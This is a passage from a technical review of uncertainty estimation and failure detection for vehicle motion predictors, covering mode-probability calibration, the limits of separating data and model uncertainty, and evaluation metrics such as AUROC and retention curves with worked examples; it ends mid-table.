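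Closest-mode training stops all the modes from merging into one average, but several of them can still cluster around the same common maneuver. Researchers also disagree about whether it prevents collapse, but their claims are compatible. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* credits it with preventing collapse, whereas Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, say it causes near-duplicate trajectories.

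### What the probability of a learned mode means

Closest-mode training also makes π_k estimate the probability that mode k will be the closest one, which depends on how many other modes are nearby. Suppose a car has a 60% chance of turning right, which six modes cover at slightly different speeds, and a 40% chance of going straight, which two modes cover. If the modes within each maneuver are equally likely to be closest, each right-turn mode gets 10% and each straight mode gets 20%. The top-ranked mode then goes straight, although a right turn is more likely. Adding the mode probabilities within each maneuver recovers the 60% and 40%, but the modes must first be grouped by maneuver.

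*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* compared different ways of cutting 64 modes to five on the nuScenes dataset. It measured error as the distance, in metres, between the actual final position and the closest of the five predicted final positions.

| Predictor | Five most probable | 64 merged into five | Trained with only five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 5.37 | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| EMP | 4.86 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
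| Wayformer | 8.29 | 3.05 | 2.98 |

Merging groups trajectories that end close together and averages them, weighted by probability. It does far better than taking the most probable modes, so the individual probabilities are a poor guide to which futures to keep. They could still be accurate, because even perfect probabilities could rank five versions of the same turn highest.

The same study also retrained only the probabilities, keeping the 64 trajectories fixed and using the shares r_k instead of the all-or-nothing choice. Wayformer's error with the five most probable modes fell from 8.29 to 5.70 metres. On the larger Waymo dataset, it fell only from 10.99 to 10.37 metres, and the proportion of scenes in which all five modes missed badly rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

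The standard deviations also change meaning, because each one now describes only the trajectories nearest its own mode. If cars end up evenly spread over 12 metres of road, a single mode has an s of 3.5 metres. With three modes, each covers 4 metres and has an s of 1.2 metres. The total spread is the same, but most of the variance is now between the modes instead of within them. A small s from a predictor with 64 modes is therefore weak evidence that the car's position is predictable.

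### Scores read from the probabilities

An uncertainty score turns the list of probabilities into one number. Two simple scores are the entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, and one minus the largest probability. Shao and colleagues use both, but write the second as minus the largest probability, which ranks scenes the same way. Entropy is zero when one maneuver has all the probability, 0.693 for an even split between two and 1.386 for an even split among four.

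| Straight | Left | Right | Stop | Entropy | 1 − largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

The scores rank the second and third rows differently. If the probabilities are calibrated, one minus the largest probability is the chance that the top-ranked maneuver is wrong, so this score suits a detector of wrong maneuvers. Entropy also rises with the number of alternatives, so it may be more useful for a planner that has to stay clear of all of them.

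Neither score works well for learned modes. Six near-identical trajectories with equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.79, even though they all describe the same maneuver. Computing the entropy of the predicted position instead avoids this problem, because the duplicates add up to nearly the same density as a single mode. This entropy has no exact formula for a mixture, so *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by sampling positions from the distribution and averaging −log p over them.

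At the fork, the position entropy is 2.11, of which 0.69 comes from the choice of branch and 1.42 from the spread in position on each branch. A single mode with a standard deviation of s = 2 metres has the same entropy. A car that may take either of two roads 20 metres apart therefore gets the same score as a car whose road is certain but whose position is uncertain by about 2 metres.

### Maneuvers missing from the list

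Softmax probabilities add up to one over the listed maneuvers, even when the car is doing something not on the list. Suppose a driver begins a U-turn and the classifier's only options are straight, left, right and stop. If its raw scores are −3, −1, −3 and −4, the softmax gives the left turn 76%. Raw scores of 7, 9, 7 and 6 give the same 76%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Even if low raw scores indicated that no listed maneuver fitted well, the probabilities would not reflect this. The entropy is 0.80 nats in both cases, not much above the 0.69 nats of an even choice between two turns.

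The mistake may not count as one in testing. Labelling rules like those of Shao and colleagues give every track one of the four labels, and where people drive on the right, a U-turn would probably be labelled a left turn. The classifier's left-turn prediction would then be scored as correct, even though the predicted trajectory ended up on the wrong road.

Developers can add a U-turn class, which works if the training data contain enough U-turns, or a catch-all class for everything else. The catch-all class learns only from the unusual behaviour in the training data, so it won't necessarily get a high probability when a car does something new.

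### Mode probabilities in recent predictors

Zhou and colleagues' predictor, which won Waymo's 2025 interaction prediction challenge, outputs six modes in order, each with its own confidence between 0 and 1. It does not use a softmax, so the confidences need not add up to one. In each training scene, the first mode within a set distance of the recorded trajectory counts as right and all the others count as wrong, including any that are just as close.

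This design could in principle give all six modes low confidence in a strange scene. But the network is never trained on an example where every confidence should be low, because training counts the closest mode as correct even when none comes within the set distance.

Zhou and colleagues do not intend their confidences to match how often each mode is right. They train them with a focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the network already fits well, and add a term that pushes the right mode's confidence at least 0.1 above the others. With the common exponent of 2, the focal loss alone is minimized by giving a confidence of about 0.31 to a mode that is right 10% of the time. This distortion keeps the modes in the same order, and Zhou and colleagues argue that order is enough for planning. That seems doubtful, because in the Las Vegas example the planner's choice changed when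 the probabilities changed but their order did not.

Benchmarks give developers little reason to calibrate mode probabilities. Waymo's main score, mean average precision, uses the confidences only to rank predictions, so squaring them all would leave it unchanged. Another common score adds (1 − p)² to the final distance error, where p is the probability of the closest mode. That term is at most 1, while the distance errors in the tests of 64-mode predictors ranged from 2 to 11 metres.

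*TrajFlow* (2025), another leading predictor on Waymo's data, uses a ranking loss to improve what the paper calls the calibration of its confidences, but a correct ranking does not make the confidences match observed rates. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) gives every mode the same probability by default. Learning the probabilities instead did not measurably change accuracy on nuScenes, so accurate trajectories do not show that the probabilities are informative.

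*DD-MDN* (2026), which predicts people's paths, returns to the full mixture NLL and argues that it can lead to calibrated probabilities, because the average NLL is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. However, training may not reach that minimum, as mode collapse shows.

Few studies measure the calibration error of mode probabilities. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes calibration as little explored in this field. Calibration is easier to check for named maneuvers, and *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) compares several ways of calibrating lane-change probabilities.

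The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out scenes. It suits classifiers whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) found in a network that recognises vehicles in photographs. With a constant of 2, the probability of a left turn in the U-turn example would drop from 76% to 51%, and the other 49% would still be split among straight, right and stop.

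## Why one predicted distribution cannot separate varied futures from ignorance

Better training can reduce mode collapse, badly fitted standard deviations and miscalibrated probabilities. But even a predictor with none of these faults would output only one probability distribution per scene. If that distribution is split 50/50 between two turns, the driver may be equally likely to take either one, or the network may have had no relevant training, and the probabilities are the same in both cases.

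### What the loss determines

Averaged over many recordings, the NLL is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. For a choice among maneuvers with true probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, the average loss is

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which training cannot change. The second is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the average loss is lowest only when q equals p. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. At a T-junction where half the cars turn left, the average loss is 0.69 for a prediction of 50/50, 0.78 for 70/30 and 2.31 for 99/1.

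Each recording shows a single outcome, as Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, so the network can learn a probability or a standard deviation only by pooling similar scenes. Where there are no similar scenes, the loss constrains neither the probabilities nor the standard deviation.

More data may not change this. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions. All the training data come from the first region, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. In the second region the outcome is always the same, but a hidden fact that has no effect in the first region determines which outcome it is. In traffic, the first region could be cars at T-junctions in a city without trams, and the second could be a tram at a T-junction where the rails curve only one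 way. Even a billion recordings of the cars would not show which way the tram will turn, though a few recordings of trams might be enough.

Model uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data could reduce, but this holds only if the data comes from places where the relevant scenes occur. Even there, those scenes may be rare. If one training scene in a million contains a tram, a dataset of 500,000 scenes has a 61% chance of containing no trams. Young proves that the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of relevant scenes.

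### Three scenes and one network

A very small network can show how the same output arises in different ways. It predicts whether a vehicle approaching a T-junction will turn right or left. Its first input, x, is how many metres the vehicle is to the right of its lane's centre, and its second is the vehicle's length. The training data contain only cars, all about 4.5 metres long and within a metre of the centre. Length was no help in predicting their turns, so its weight stayed at its starting value of zero. The trained network outputs

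P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

This fits the recorded cars well. Half of the cars in the centre of the lane turn right, as do 88% of those a metre to the right of centre. The vehicle then encounters three scenes.

- **Scene A** is a car in the centre of its lane with its indicator off. The network outputs 50/50, which is correct.
- **Scene B** is a 30-metre tram, also in the centre of its lane, on rails that only curve right. The network again outputs 50/50.
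- **Scene C** is a 16-metre truck that has swung 2.3 metres to the right to make room for a tight left turn. The network outputs a 99% chance of a right turn.

| Scene | Output (right/left) | What happens | Entropy | 1 − largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | Either turn, equally often | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| B | 50/50 | Right turn | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| C | 99/1 | Left turn | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The output in B depends on where training happened to start. If the weight on length had started and stayed at 0.1 for each metre above 4.5, the predictions for cars would hardly have changed, but the network would have given the tram a 93% chance of turning right. With a weight of −0.1, it would have given the tram a 7% chance. Several networks trained from different starting points would probably agree in A and might well disagree in B, which is why developers use ensembles.

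The predictor's output is the same in A and B, so any score computed from that output alone, whether entropy, variance or a more elaborate formula, is also the same and cannot separate them. *Trajectory Entropy* (2025), for example, combines the distances between predicted trajectories with the confidence in each. The score is low when the trajectories are close together or one has most of the confidence, and high when they spread out with similar confidences. It may describe well how open the predicted future is, but it would still be equal in A and B.

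Scene C is more dangerous. An entropy threshold of 0.5 flags A and B but not C. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would flag C, but also every scene in which the less likely turn has a probability above about 0.9%. Any threshold that flags C also flags A, because C has the lower entropy.

Splitting the predicted distribution's spread into parts doesn't separate varied futures from ignorance. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) separates a mixture's spread between modes from its spread within them. At an ordinary fork, however, the spread between modes comes from drivers' choices, so the two parts can't be read as model uncertainty and data uncertainty respectively.

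Zhang and Alanwar split the spread within each mode into a bounded drift and random noise. A drift spread evenly over 3 metres in either direction has a variance of 3 square metres. Combined with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 metre, it has the same total variance as noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres alone, so a loss that depends only on the total cannot separate them. Their loss also uses the shape of the distribution, because evenly spread errors look different from a bell curve. This works because drift and noise both affect the recorded outcomes, but a network's ignorance of trams has no effect on recordings of cars, so the loss cannot detect it from those recordings.

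The problem can also occur in familiar scenes. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. This prediction is calibrated whether the coin is fair or belongs to a group of coins with opposite biases that the predictor can't tell apart. Similarly, a motion predictor that ignores indicators can give calibrated probabilities for a car's turns, even though the indicators would make those turns easier to predict.

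The spread of the predicted distribution is also an unreliable measure of data uncertainty in an unfamiliar scene. In scene B, the true data uncertainty is zero because the rails allow only one turn, yet the predicted distribution has the maximum entropy for two options. *JUCAL* (2026), which calibrates estimates of both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that the initial estimate of data uncertainty can be very imprecise when model uncertainty is large.

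### Three uses of the NLL

Papers on motion prediction use the term negative log-likelihood (NLL) for calculations made at different times, and only one of these calculations is available when the vehicle needs a warning.

The NLL training loss is calculated on recorded futures. Scene C contributes nothing to it because the training data contains no trucks.

In testing, engineers use the NLL as a metric. They run the finished predictor on recorded scenes and take the negative log of the probability it gave to what happened. In scene C that probability was 1%, so the NLL is −log 0.01 = 4.6, which indicates a serious failure.

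While the vehicle is driving, the real future has not happened yet, so the software can only average the NLL over futures sampled from the predictor's own output. Distelzweig and colleagues estimate entropy this way. In scene C, 99% of the samples would be right turns with an NLL of 0.01, and 1% would be left turns with an NLL of 4.6. The average is 0.056, which is 82 times smaller than the NLL of the left turn that the truck actually makes.

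For a calibrated predictor, the average NLL over many test scenes equals the average entropy of its outputs. This holds only on average and for scenes like those in the test. In a single scene like C, the two can differ greatly, so a close match in testing does not make entropy a good substitute for the NLL there.

The vehicle can calculate the true NLL only after observing what happened, which is too late for the prediction in question. In 3 seconds at 40 mph, a vehicle covers the distance it needed for a gentle stop. The result can still help with later predictions. If a truck has spent the past second moving away from its forecast path, that is some reason to trust the next forecast for that truck less. This should work better for errors that build up gradually than for sudden ones, such as when a car pulls out unexpectedly.

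### Outputs often widen, but not reliably

The output need not reveal that a scene is unfamiliar, but it may still carry some evidence of it. A network's outputs usually change gradually with its inputs, so an unfamiliar scene that resembles both familiar left turns and familiar right turns will tend to get a prediction that splits probability between left and right. If this happened often enough, high entropy would be more common in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones, and a detector could make some use of it.

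The same gradual change can also make the output more extreme. The small network gives a 99% chance of a right turn when x is 2.3 metres. When x is 5 metres, which is far outside its training data, it gives 99.995%. Whether the output widens or narrows depends on the direction in which the scene differs from the training data.

Kendall and Gal's two experiments on unfamiliar photographs in 2017 gave conflicting results. In motion prediction, Distelzweig and colleagues simulated sensor faults by removing part of a vehicle's past track or part of the lane map. Prediction errors grew in the examples they show, and total uncertainty generally rose with minADE. But they combined the outputs of several networks, so total uncertainty included disagreement between the networks as well as the spread of each network's predictions. Their results are therefore only weak evidence about the output of a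 single network.

Developers could add strange scenes to the training data and train the network to predict wide distributions for them. This would help with those scenes and perhaps similar ones. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets for testing uncertainty estimates, notes that one family of methods needs such data and that collecting it may not be feasible in many applications.

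### Training a separate output for ignorance

The network could also output its model uncertainty separately, by predicting a distribution over the probability of a right turn instead of a single probability. This second-order distribution should have a sharp peak at 0.5 in scene A and be flat from 0 to 1 in scene B. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, so both predict a right turn half the time. It is difficult to find a loss that would train the network to produce these different distributions, because each recording shows only one turn.

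Bengs and colleagues first studied losses that average the ordinary NLL over the second-order distribution. If right and left turns are equally common, a sharp peak at 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, while a flat distribution has an average loss of 1. The loss is always lowest for a single peak at the observed frequency, however little data there is. Three right turns in five recordings would therefore give the same complete certainty as 3,000 in 5,000.

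Several methods penalize predictions for moving away from the flat distribution, including evidential networks, which output an amount of evidence for each prediction. Bengs and colleagues tested the effect of this penalty by simulating tosses of a fair coin and finding the output with the lowest loss. They used squared error on the probabilities and report similar results for the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The table gives the entropy of that output for several penalty weights. An entropy of 0 means a single peak, and about 10 means a flat distribution.

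| Weight on penalty | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With the three larger weights, uncertainty falls as the data grow. But after 1,000 tosses it ranges from 0 to 8.2, depending on a setting the developer chose. The results were nearly the same for a coin that landed heads only 5% of the time. The network is certain from the start if the weight is very small, and it never becomes certain, even with unlimited data, if the weight is large enough.

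These results left open whether a different loss might work. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the analysis to all losses, both for categories such as maneuvers and for continuous quantities such as positions. They conclude that there "seems to be no loss function" that rewards an accurate report of model uncertainty.

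This follows from their definition of the expected loss. Suppose the evidence justifies a second-order distribution Q over the probability of a right turn. The chance that the next vehicle turns right is the mean of Q, and a single turn provides no other information about Q. The expected loss of any output therefore depends on Q only through its mean. The sharp peak and the flat distribution have the same mean, so the same outputs are best whichever one the evidence justifies. No loss on single outcomes can therefore make each correct report the unique best choice when the evidence justifies it.

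A developer can still estimate model uncertainty by adding an assumption, called a prior, about which predictions were plausible before training, and calculating how far the data narrow them down. Bengs and colleagues argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. The resulting uncertainty depends partly on the assumption, and no recording can show directly whether it is right.

### Two outcomes for the same scene

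Pairs of outcomes contain information that single outcomes lack. Suppose a predictor gives a 50% chance of a right turn at each of many junctions, and two cars face exactly the same circumstances at each one. If the chance really is 50% at every junction, both cars turn right 25% of the time. Suppose instead that 90% of cars turn right at half the junctions and 10% do at the other half, and the predictor can't tell the two kinds apart. Single cars still turn right 50% of the time, but both cars in a pair turn right (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 41% of the time.

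The difference between 0.41 and 0.5² is 0.16, which is the variance of the true probabilities around the predicted one. Its square root, 0.4, is how far the prediction is from the true probability at every junction in the group. If all the junctions had an even split, the difference would be zero.

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. The network predicts the first car's turn, then receives the actual turn as an extra input and predicts the second car's turn. At the mixed junctions, a right turn by the first car should raise the predicted chance that the second turns right from 50% to 0.41 / 0.5 = 82%. At junctions with an even split, the chance should stay at 50%. The first outcome improves the second prediction only if the network was missing something about the scene, so the size of the change measures how much was missing.

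They tested the method on small photographs. More than 50 people had labelled each one, which gave good estimates of the true label probabilities. In a harder version, they added more classes and scrambled the centre of each photograph. For one comparison network, they counted all the spread in its output as ignorance. The table gives each network's average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities, summed over the classes, alongside the network's own estimate of that gap.

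| Network | Estimated gap | Actual gap | Estimated gap, harder version | Actual gap, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output spread treated as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The two networks were about equally accurate, but the first overestimated its ignorance by a factor of two in the original version and four in the harder one. The network trained on pairs came much closer, underestimating its ignorance modestly in both versions.

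In another of their experiments, which is closer to driving, a network learned to imitate expert paths across a simulated frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the network could see it only half the time. The two paths in each training pair avoided the same patch. When the patch was hidden, ordinary imitation would have crossed the lake at random, while the pair-based method rejected those crossings and kept to paths around the lake.

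Even with pairs, the guarantee applies only on average over scenes like those in training. It could reveal that a predictor is ignoring indicators, but it does not cover the tram in scene B or the truck in scene C. Johnson and colleagues saw signs of this limit in a language experiment. Their confidence measure should never exceed 1, but it occasionally reached about 10,000, usually when the network had generated a malformed answer unlike its training data.

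Traffic also provides almost no true pairs, meaning two outcomes of the same scene. A recorded scene plays out once, and the next car at the same junction has a different speed, driver and surrounding traffic. Developers could match scenes that the network represents similarly, but this would hide the missing information they want to detect. If the network ignores indicators, a car signalling left may be matched with one signalling right. If half of the matched cars turn each way, two picked at random both turn right 25% of the time, the same rate as if every driver were undecided. A simulator can replay the same scene many times, but the different outcomes come from its model of drivers, which may have the same errors as the predictor.

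### Whether failure detection needs the separation

A failure detector may not need to distinguish between causes of uncertainty. If failure means that the top-ranked maneuver was wrong, a 50/50 prediction in scene A will fail half the time, and the detector should flag it. Data uncertainty and model uncertainty can both cause large errors, so a score that mixes them could still rank predictions well.

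Malinin and colleagues argue that an uncertainty score should follow the likelihood and size of the error, and that sorting scenes into familiar and shifted ones is a poor substitute. Their results on weather data from 2018 and 2019 support this. Single models classified rain and snow correctly in 67% of cases from familiar climates and 45% from unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar climates would therefore have missed the third of familiar cases that the models got wrong and raised false alarms on the 45% of unfamiliar cases they got right.

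This is a good reason to test scores against actual errors, but the vehicle must also decide how to respond to a flag. Suppose it meets 1,000 scenes like A for every scene like B. If it called a remote operator whenever the output was 50/50, 1,000 of every 1,001 calls would be about ordinary junctions. Developers have a similar problem when they choose new training data, since more data would improve predictions only in scenes like B.

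Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty also does not help detect the failure in scene C, where the output contains very little of either. A detector could catch that failure only by using information beyond the output, such as the truck's length, which is more than three times that of any vehicle in the training data.

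## How a failure detector is measured

Researchers test an uncertainty score in two ways. They check whether it ranks predictions by error, so that the forecasts it flags are the worst ones, and whether it distinguishes shifted scenes from familiar ones. According to Malinin and colleagues, most earlier work used the second test. A score can do well on one test and badly on the other, as six invented scenes show.

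| Scene | Score | Shifted? | Failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a T-junction, no indicator | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Another car at the same junction | 0.7 | No | No |
| Pickup towed backwards | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Car on a snowy motorway | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| Tram on straight rails | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Car following its lane | 0.1 | No | No |

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If failures are the positive cases, there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a failure and a success. The failure at the junction outscores all four successes and the towed pickup outscores three, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.88. If shifted scenes are the positive cases, there are nine pairs. Each shifted scene outscores only one unshifted scene, the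 car following its lane, so AUROC is 3/9, or 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Both results would appear in a paper as "AUROC", so readers need to check which cases the testers counted as positive.

The curve in the name plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold falls. When failures are the positive cases, a threshold of 0.8 catches one of the two failures with no false alarms, and a threshold of 0.45 catches both with one false alarm among the four successes. The area under this curve is again 0.88.

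A shift AUROC also depends on how the testers labelled the scenes. Malinin and colleagues label motion-prediction scenes by city and weather. Their training data came from Moscow, so a car holding its lane on a dry day in Ann Arbor counts as shifted. A low AUROC on such labels may be partly because many of the "shifted" scenes were ordinary.

Even an ideal score can't reach an AUROC of 1 if some failures are random. Suppose half of all scenes are easy and never fail, and the other half are junctions where the top-ranked maneuver is wrong half the time. A score equal to the true chance of failure would reach only 0.83, because no information available in advance shows at which junctions the prediction will fail.

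A score can also have a high AUROC just because it identifies situations in which predictions often fail. Suppose predictions fail for 30% of turning cars and 2% of cars going straight, and a fifth of cars are turning. A score that is 1 for a turning car and 0 for any other has an AUROC of 0.82, though it has no information about which predictions for turning cars will fail. Testers therefore need to compare a detector with a simple baseline. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained a detector on the internal signals of a network that plans the car's own path, and it reached an AUROC of 0.868. A detector that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

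### Retention curves

AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, but position errors vary in size. Shao and colleagues therefore use AUROC only for wrong maneuvers. For trajectories, they use a retention curve, which they call a cut-off curve. To draw one, testers remove predictions from most to least uncertain and plot how the average error of the rest changes.

For example, five predictions might have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 4.0 metres. Malinin and colleagues replace each removed prediction with the true outcome, as if a person had supplied the answer, so its error becomes zero and the average still covers all five. The ideal order removes the largest error first. In the bad order below, the prediction with the 4.0-metre error has the lowest uncertainty, so it comes last, and the other four are in the right order.

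| Predictions kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, ideal order (m) | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average error, bad order (m) | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0 |

The horizontal axis shows the share of predictions kept, and straight lines join the points. The area under the curve is 0.23 for the ideal order and 0.81 for the bad one. A random order gives, on average, a straight line from 1.08 to 0, with an area of 0.54.

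The raw area mixes the predictor's accuracy with the detector's quality. Suppose a second predictor is off by 0.4 metres every time. Its area is 0.20 whatever the order, which beats the first predictor with a perfect detector, even though there is nothing for a detector to find. Shao and colleagues separate the two with an improvement score:

improvement = (random − score) / (random − ideal)

where each term is an area. It is 1 for the ideal order and 0 on average for a random one. The bad order scores (0.54 − 0.81) / (0.54 − 0.23), or −0.87. If the 4.0-metre error came out second, just after the 0.5-metre one, the area would be 0.37 and the improvement score 0.55.

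The improvement score has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how accurate the predictor is overall. If all five errors were ten times larger, every area would grow tenfold and the improvement score would stay the same, even though the predictor would be far less accurate. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns against judging a detector's score without considering the accuracy of the model the detector monitors. Adding a detector can also make the predictor less accurate, for example through an extra term in the training loss, and the improvement score would not show this. It therefore makes sense to report the average error before any removal alongside the improvement score.

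### Averaging over the kept predictions

Shao and colleagues average the error over the remaining predictions only. In the bad order, this average rises as predictions are removed, from 1.08 to 1.23, 1.5, 2.1 and finally 4.0 metres. How removed predictions are treated also changes the improvement score. The order that removes the 4.0-metre error second scores 0.55 when removed predictions count as zero and about 0.73 when they are excluded from the average.

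It is not always clear which convention a paper uses. Wiederer and colleagues describe averaging over the remaining samples, but they report an area of 0.536 for a random order, exactly half their predictor's average error of 1.072 metres. That fits the other convention, in which removed predictions count as zero error.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that averaging over the kept cases gives too much weight to confident failures, because these are still kept when few other cases are left to dilute them. In one test on photographs, a classifier scored better on the resulting area even though it was less accurate than another classifier and worse at ranking its own mistakes. The difference came from a few very confident mistakes by the other classifier, on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly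 labelled.

Extra weight on confident failures is less useful for a vehicle than it might seem. These are the failures a detector will miss, but the weight depends on how few predictions are left, not on how dangerous the failure is. A vehicle that acts on 95% of its forecasts also never operates at the end of the curve where few predictions are left and a single error counts most.

### F1-retention

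Malinin and colleagues note two problems with error-retention curves. If most errors are about the same size, the area under the curve depends more on the predictor than on the order in which predictions are removed. When few predictions are left, the remaining error is mostly random variation that no score could capture.

Their second measure first sets an error limit, below which a prediction counts as acceptable. Precision P is the share of kept predictions that are acceptable, and recall R is the share of acceptable predictions that are kept. The F1 score combines them:

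F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With an error limit of 1 metre, four of the five predictions are acceptable. Keeping all five gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. In the ideal order, removing the prediction with the 4.0-metre error raises F1 to 1, and further removals lower it to 0.86, 0.67 and 0.40 because they discard acceptable predictions. In the bad order, F1 falls with every removal, to 0.75, 0.57, 0.33 and 0. The area under the F1 curve is 0.67 for the ideal order and 0.42 for the bad one, and a larger area is better here.

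This measure penalizes a detector for discarding good forecasts, which a retention curve never does. But it can also get worse when the predictor improves. If the fifth prediction were acceptable too, the area under the ideal order would fall from 0.67 to 0.61. Traub and colleagues found that the area falls as accuracy rises once more than about 56% of predictions are acceptable, a level that most useful predictors should exceed. The area is therefore a poor way to compare predictors. Malinin and colleagues also report F1 with 95% of predictions kept, because they think a system should reject no more than 5% of its inputs, and this is closer to how a vehicle would use the score.

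### The choice of error

A retention curve can use any measure of error, and the choice can change whether a detector scores well or badly. minADE ignores the probabilities assigned to the predicted trajectories, so a predictor can have a low error even if it gave the true future a 2% chance. The weighted ADE multiplies each trajectory's ADE by its probability and sums the results, so it penalizes that predictor heavily.

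The weighted ADE is also flawed, because it doesn't favour a predictor that finds every real outcome. Malinin and colleagues illustrate this with a T-junction. Suppose cars end up 10 metres to the left or right with equal chance. A predictor that outputs both outcomes at 50% has a weighted error of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 metres. A predictor that outputs only the empty middle is also off by 10 metres, and it does slightly better than the first if the cars scatter a little around each outcome. The gap in the paper's example is far larger, 201.5 for the two outcomes against 101.5 for the middle, apparently because it uses squared distances.

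To fix this, they introduced the corrected NLL as the main error measure for motion prediction in their Shifts benchmark. It is the mixture NLL with every standard deviation fixed at 1 metre. For trajectories with probabilities c₁ to c_D over T time steps, it is equivalent to

cNLL = −log Σ c_k exp(−½ (d²_k1 + … + d²_kT))

where d_kt is the distance between trajectory k and the actual position at step t. The correction subtracts a constant, T log 2π, so that a single exact trajectory scores zero. In their version of the junction example, predicting both outcomes scores 1.09 and predicting the middle scores 50.75.

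Two invented predictions, each with 25 time steps as in the benchmark, show how the three measures can disagree.

| Prediction | minADE | Weighted ADE | Corrected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True future exact but given 2%; the other trajectory 4 m off at every step, given 98% | 0 m | 3.9 m | 3.9 |
| All trajectories 1 m off at every step | 1 m | 1 m | 12.5 |

A detector that assigns more uncertainty to the first prediction orders the predictions correctly under the weighted ADE and incorrectly under the other two measures. The corrected NLL does count the low probability, but only as much as an error of 0.56 metres at every step. It squares distances and sums them over 25 steps, so they easily outweigh probabilities. When a predictor ranks maneuvers wrongly, as probably happens in Las Vegas, the weighted ADE is the better test of a detector, even though it is a poor guide to which predictor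 is best.

Wiederer and colleagues object that the corrected NLL ignores the standard deviations a predictor outputs, so predicting them accurately doesn't improve the score. They prefer the ordinary mixture NLL for judging predictions.

The choice of error measure also affects scores in real tests. One detector tested by Shao and colleagues had an improvement score of 0.73 using the smallest error among several networks' trajectories and 0.81 using their average error.

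### When failures are rare

Suppose 1% of predictions fail, and a detector catches 90% of the failures while raising false alarms on 10% of the good predictions. Out of 10,000 predictions, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 990 of the 9,900 good predictions. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

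AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares one failure with one success, regardless of how rare failures are. This detector's AUROC would typically be 0.9 or higher. If 20% of predictions failed and the detector behaved the same way, its AUROC would not change, but 69% of its alarms would be real.

Test data often contain a higher share of failures than ordinary driving. Malinin and colleagues, for example, deliberately sampled more scenes in which the fleet's own predictor had made mistakes. This gives testers more failures to study, but the share of alarms that are correct would be higher on such data than on the road.

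Average precision is more sensitive than AUROC to how rare failures are. It is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over the thresholds at which the detector catches each further failure. A random score gets an average precision about equal to the failure rate, so the result means little without that rate. Advani and colleagues also tested detectors on a network that draws lane maps. When they raised the minimum error that counted as a failure from 0.3 to 0.75 metres, the failure rate fell from 80% to 14%. A random score's average precision would have fallen from about 0.80 to 0.14, while the AUROC of one of their detectors stayed between 0.70 and 0.78.

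### Comparing results across studies

Some studies report the correlation between uncertainty and error instead, as Chugh and Dorn do for their motorway predictor. None of these measures can replace another. The table shows four of them for the five predictions above, which have uncertainty scores of 1 to 5. For AUROC, any error over 1 metre counts as a failure.

| When the 4.0 m error is removed | AUROC | Correlation | Retention area (m) | Improvement score |
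|---|---|---|---|---|
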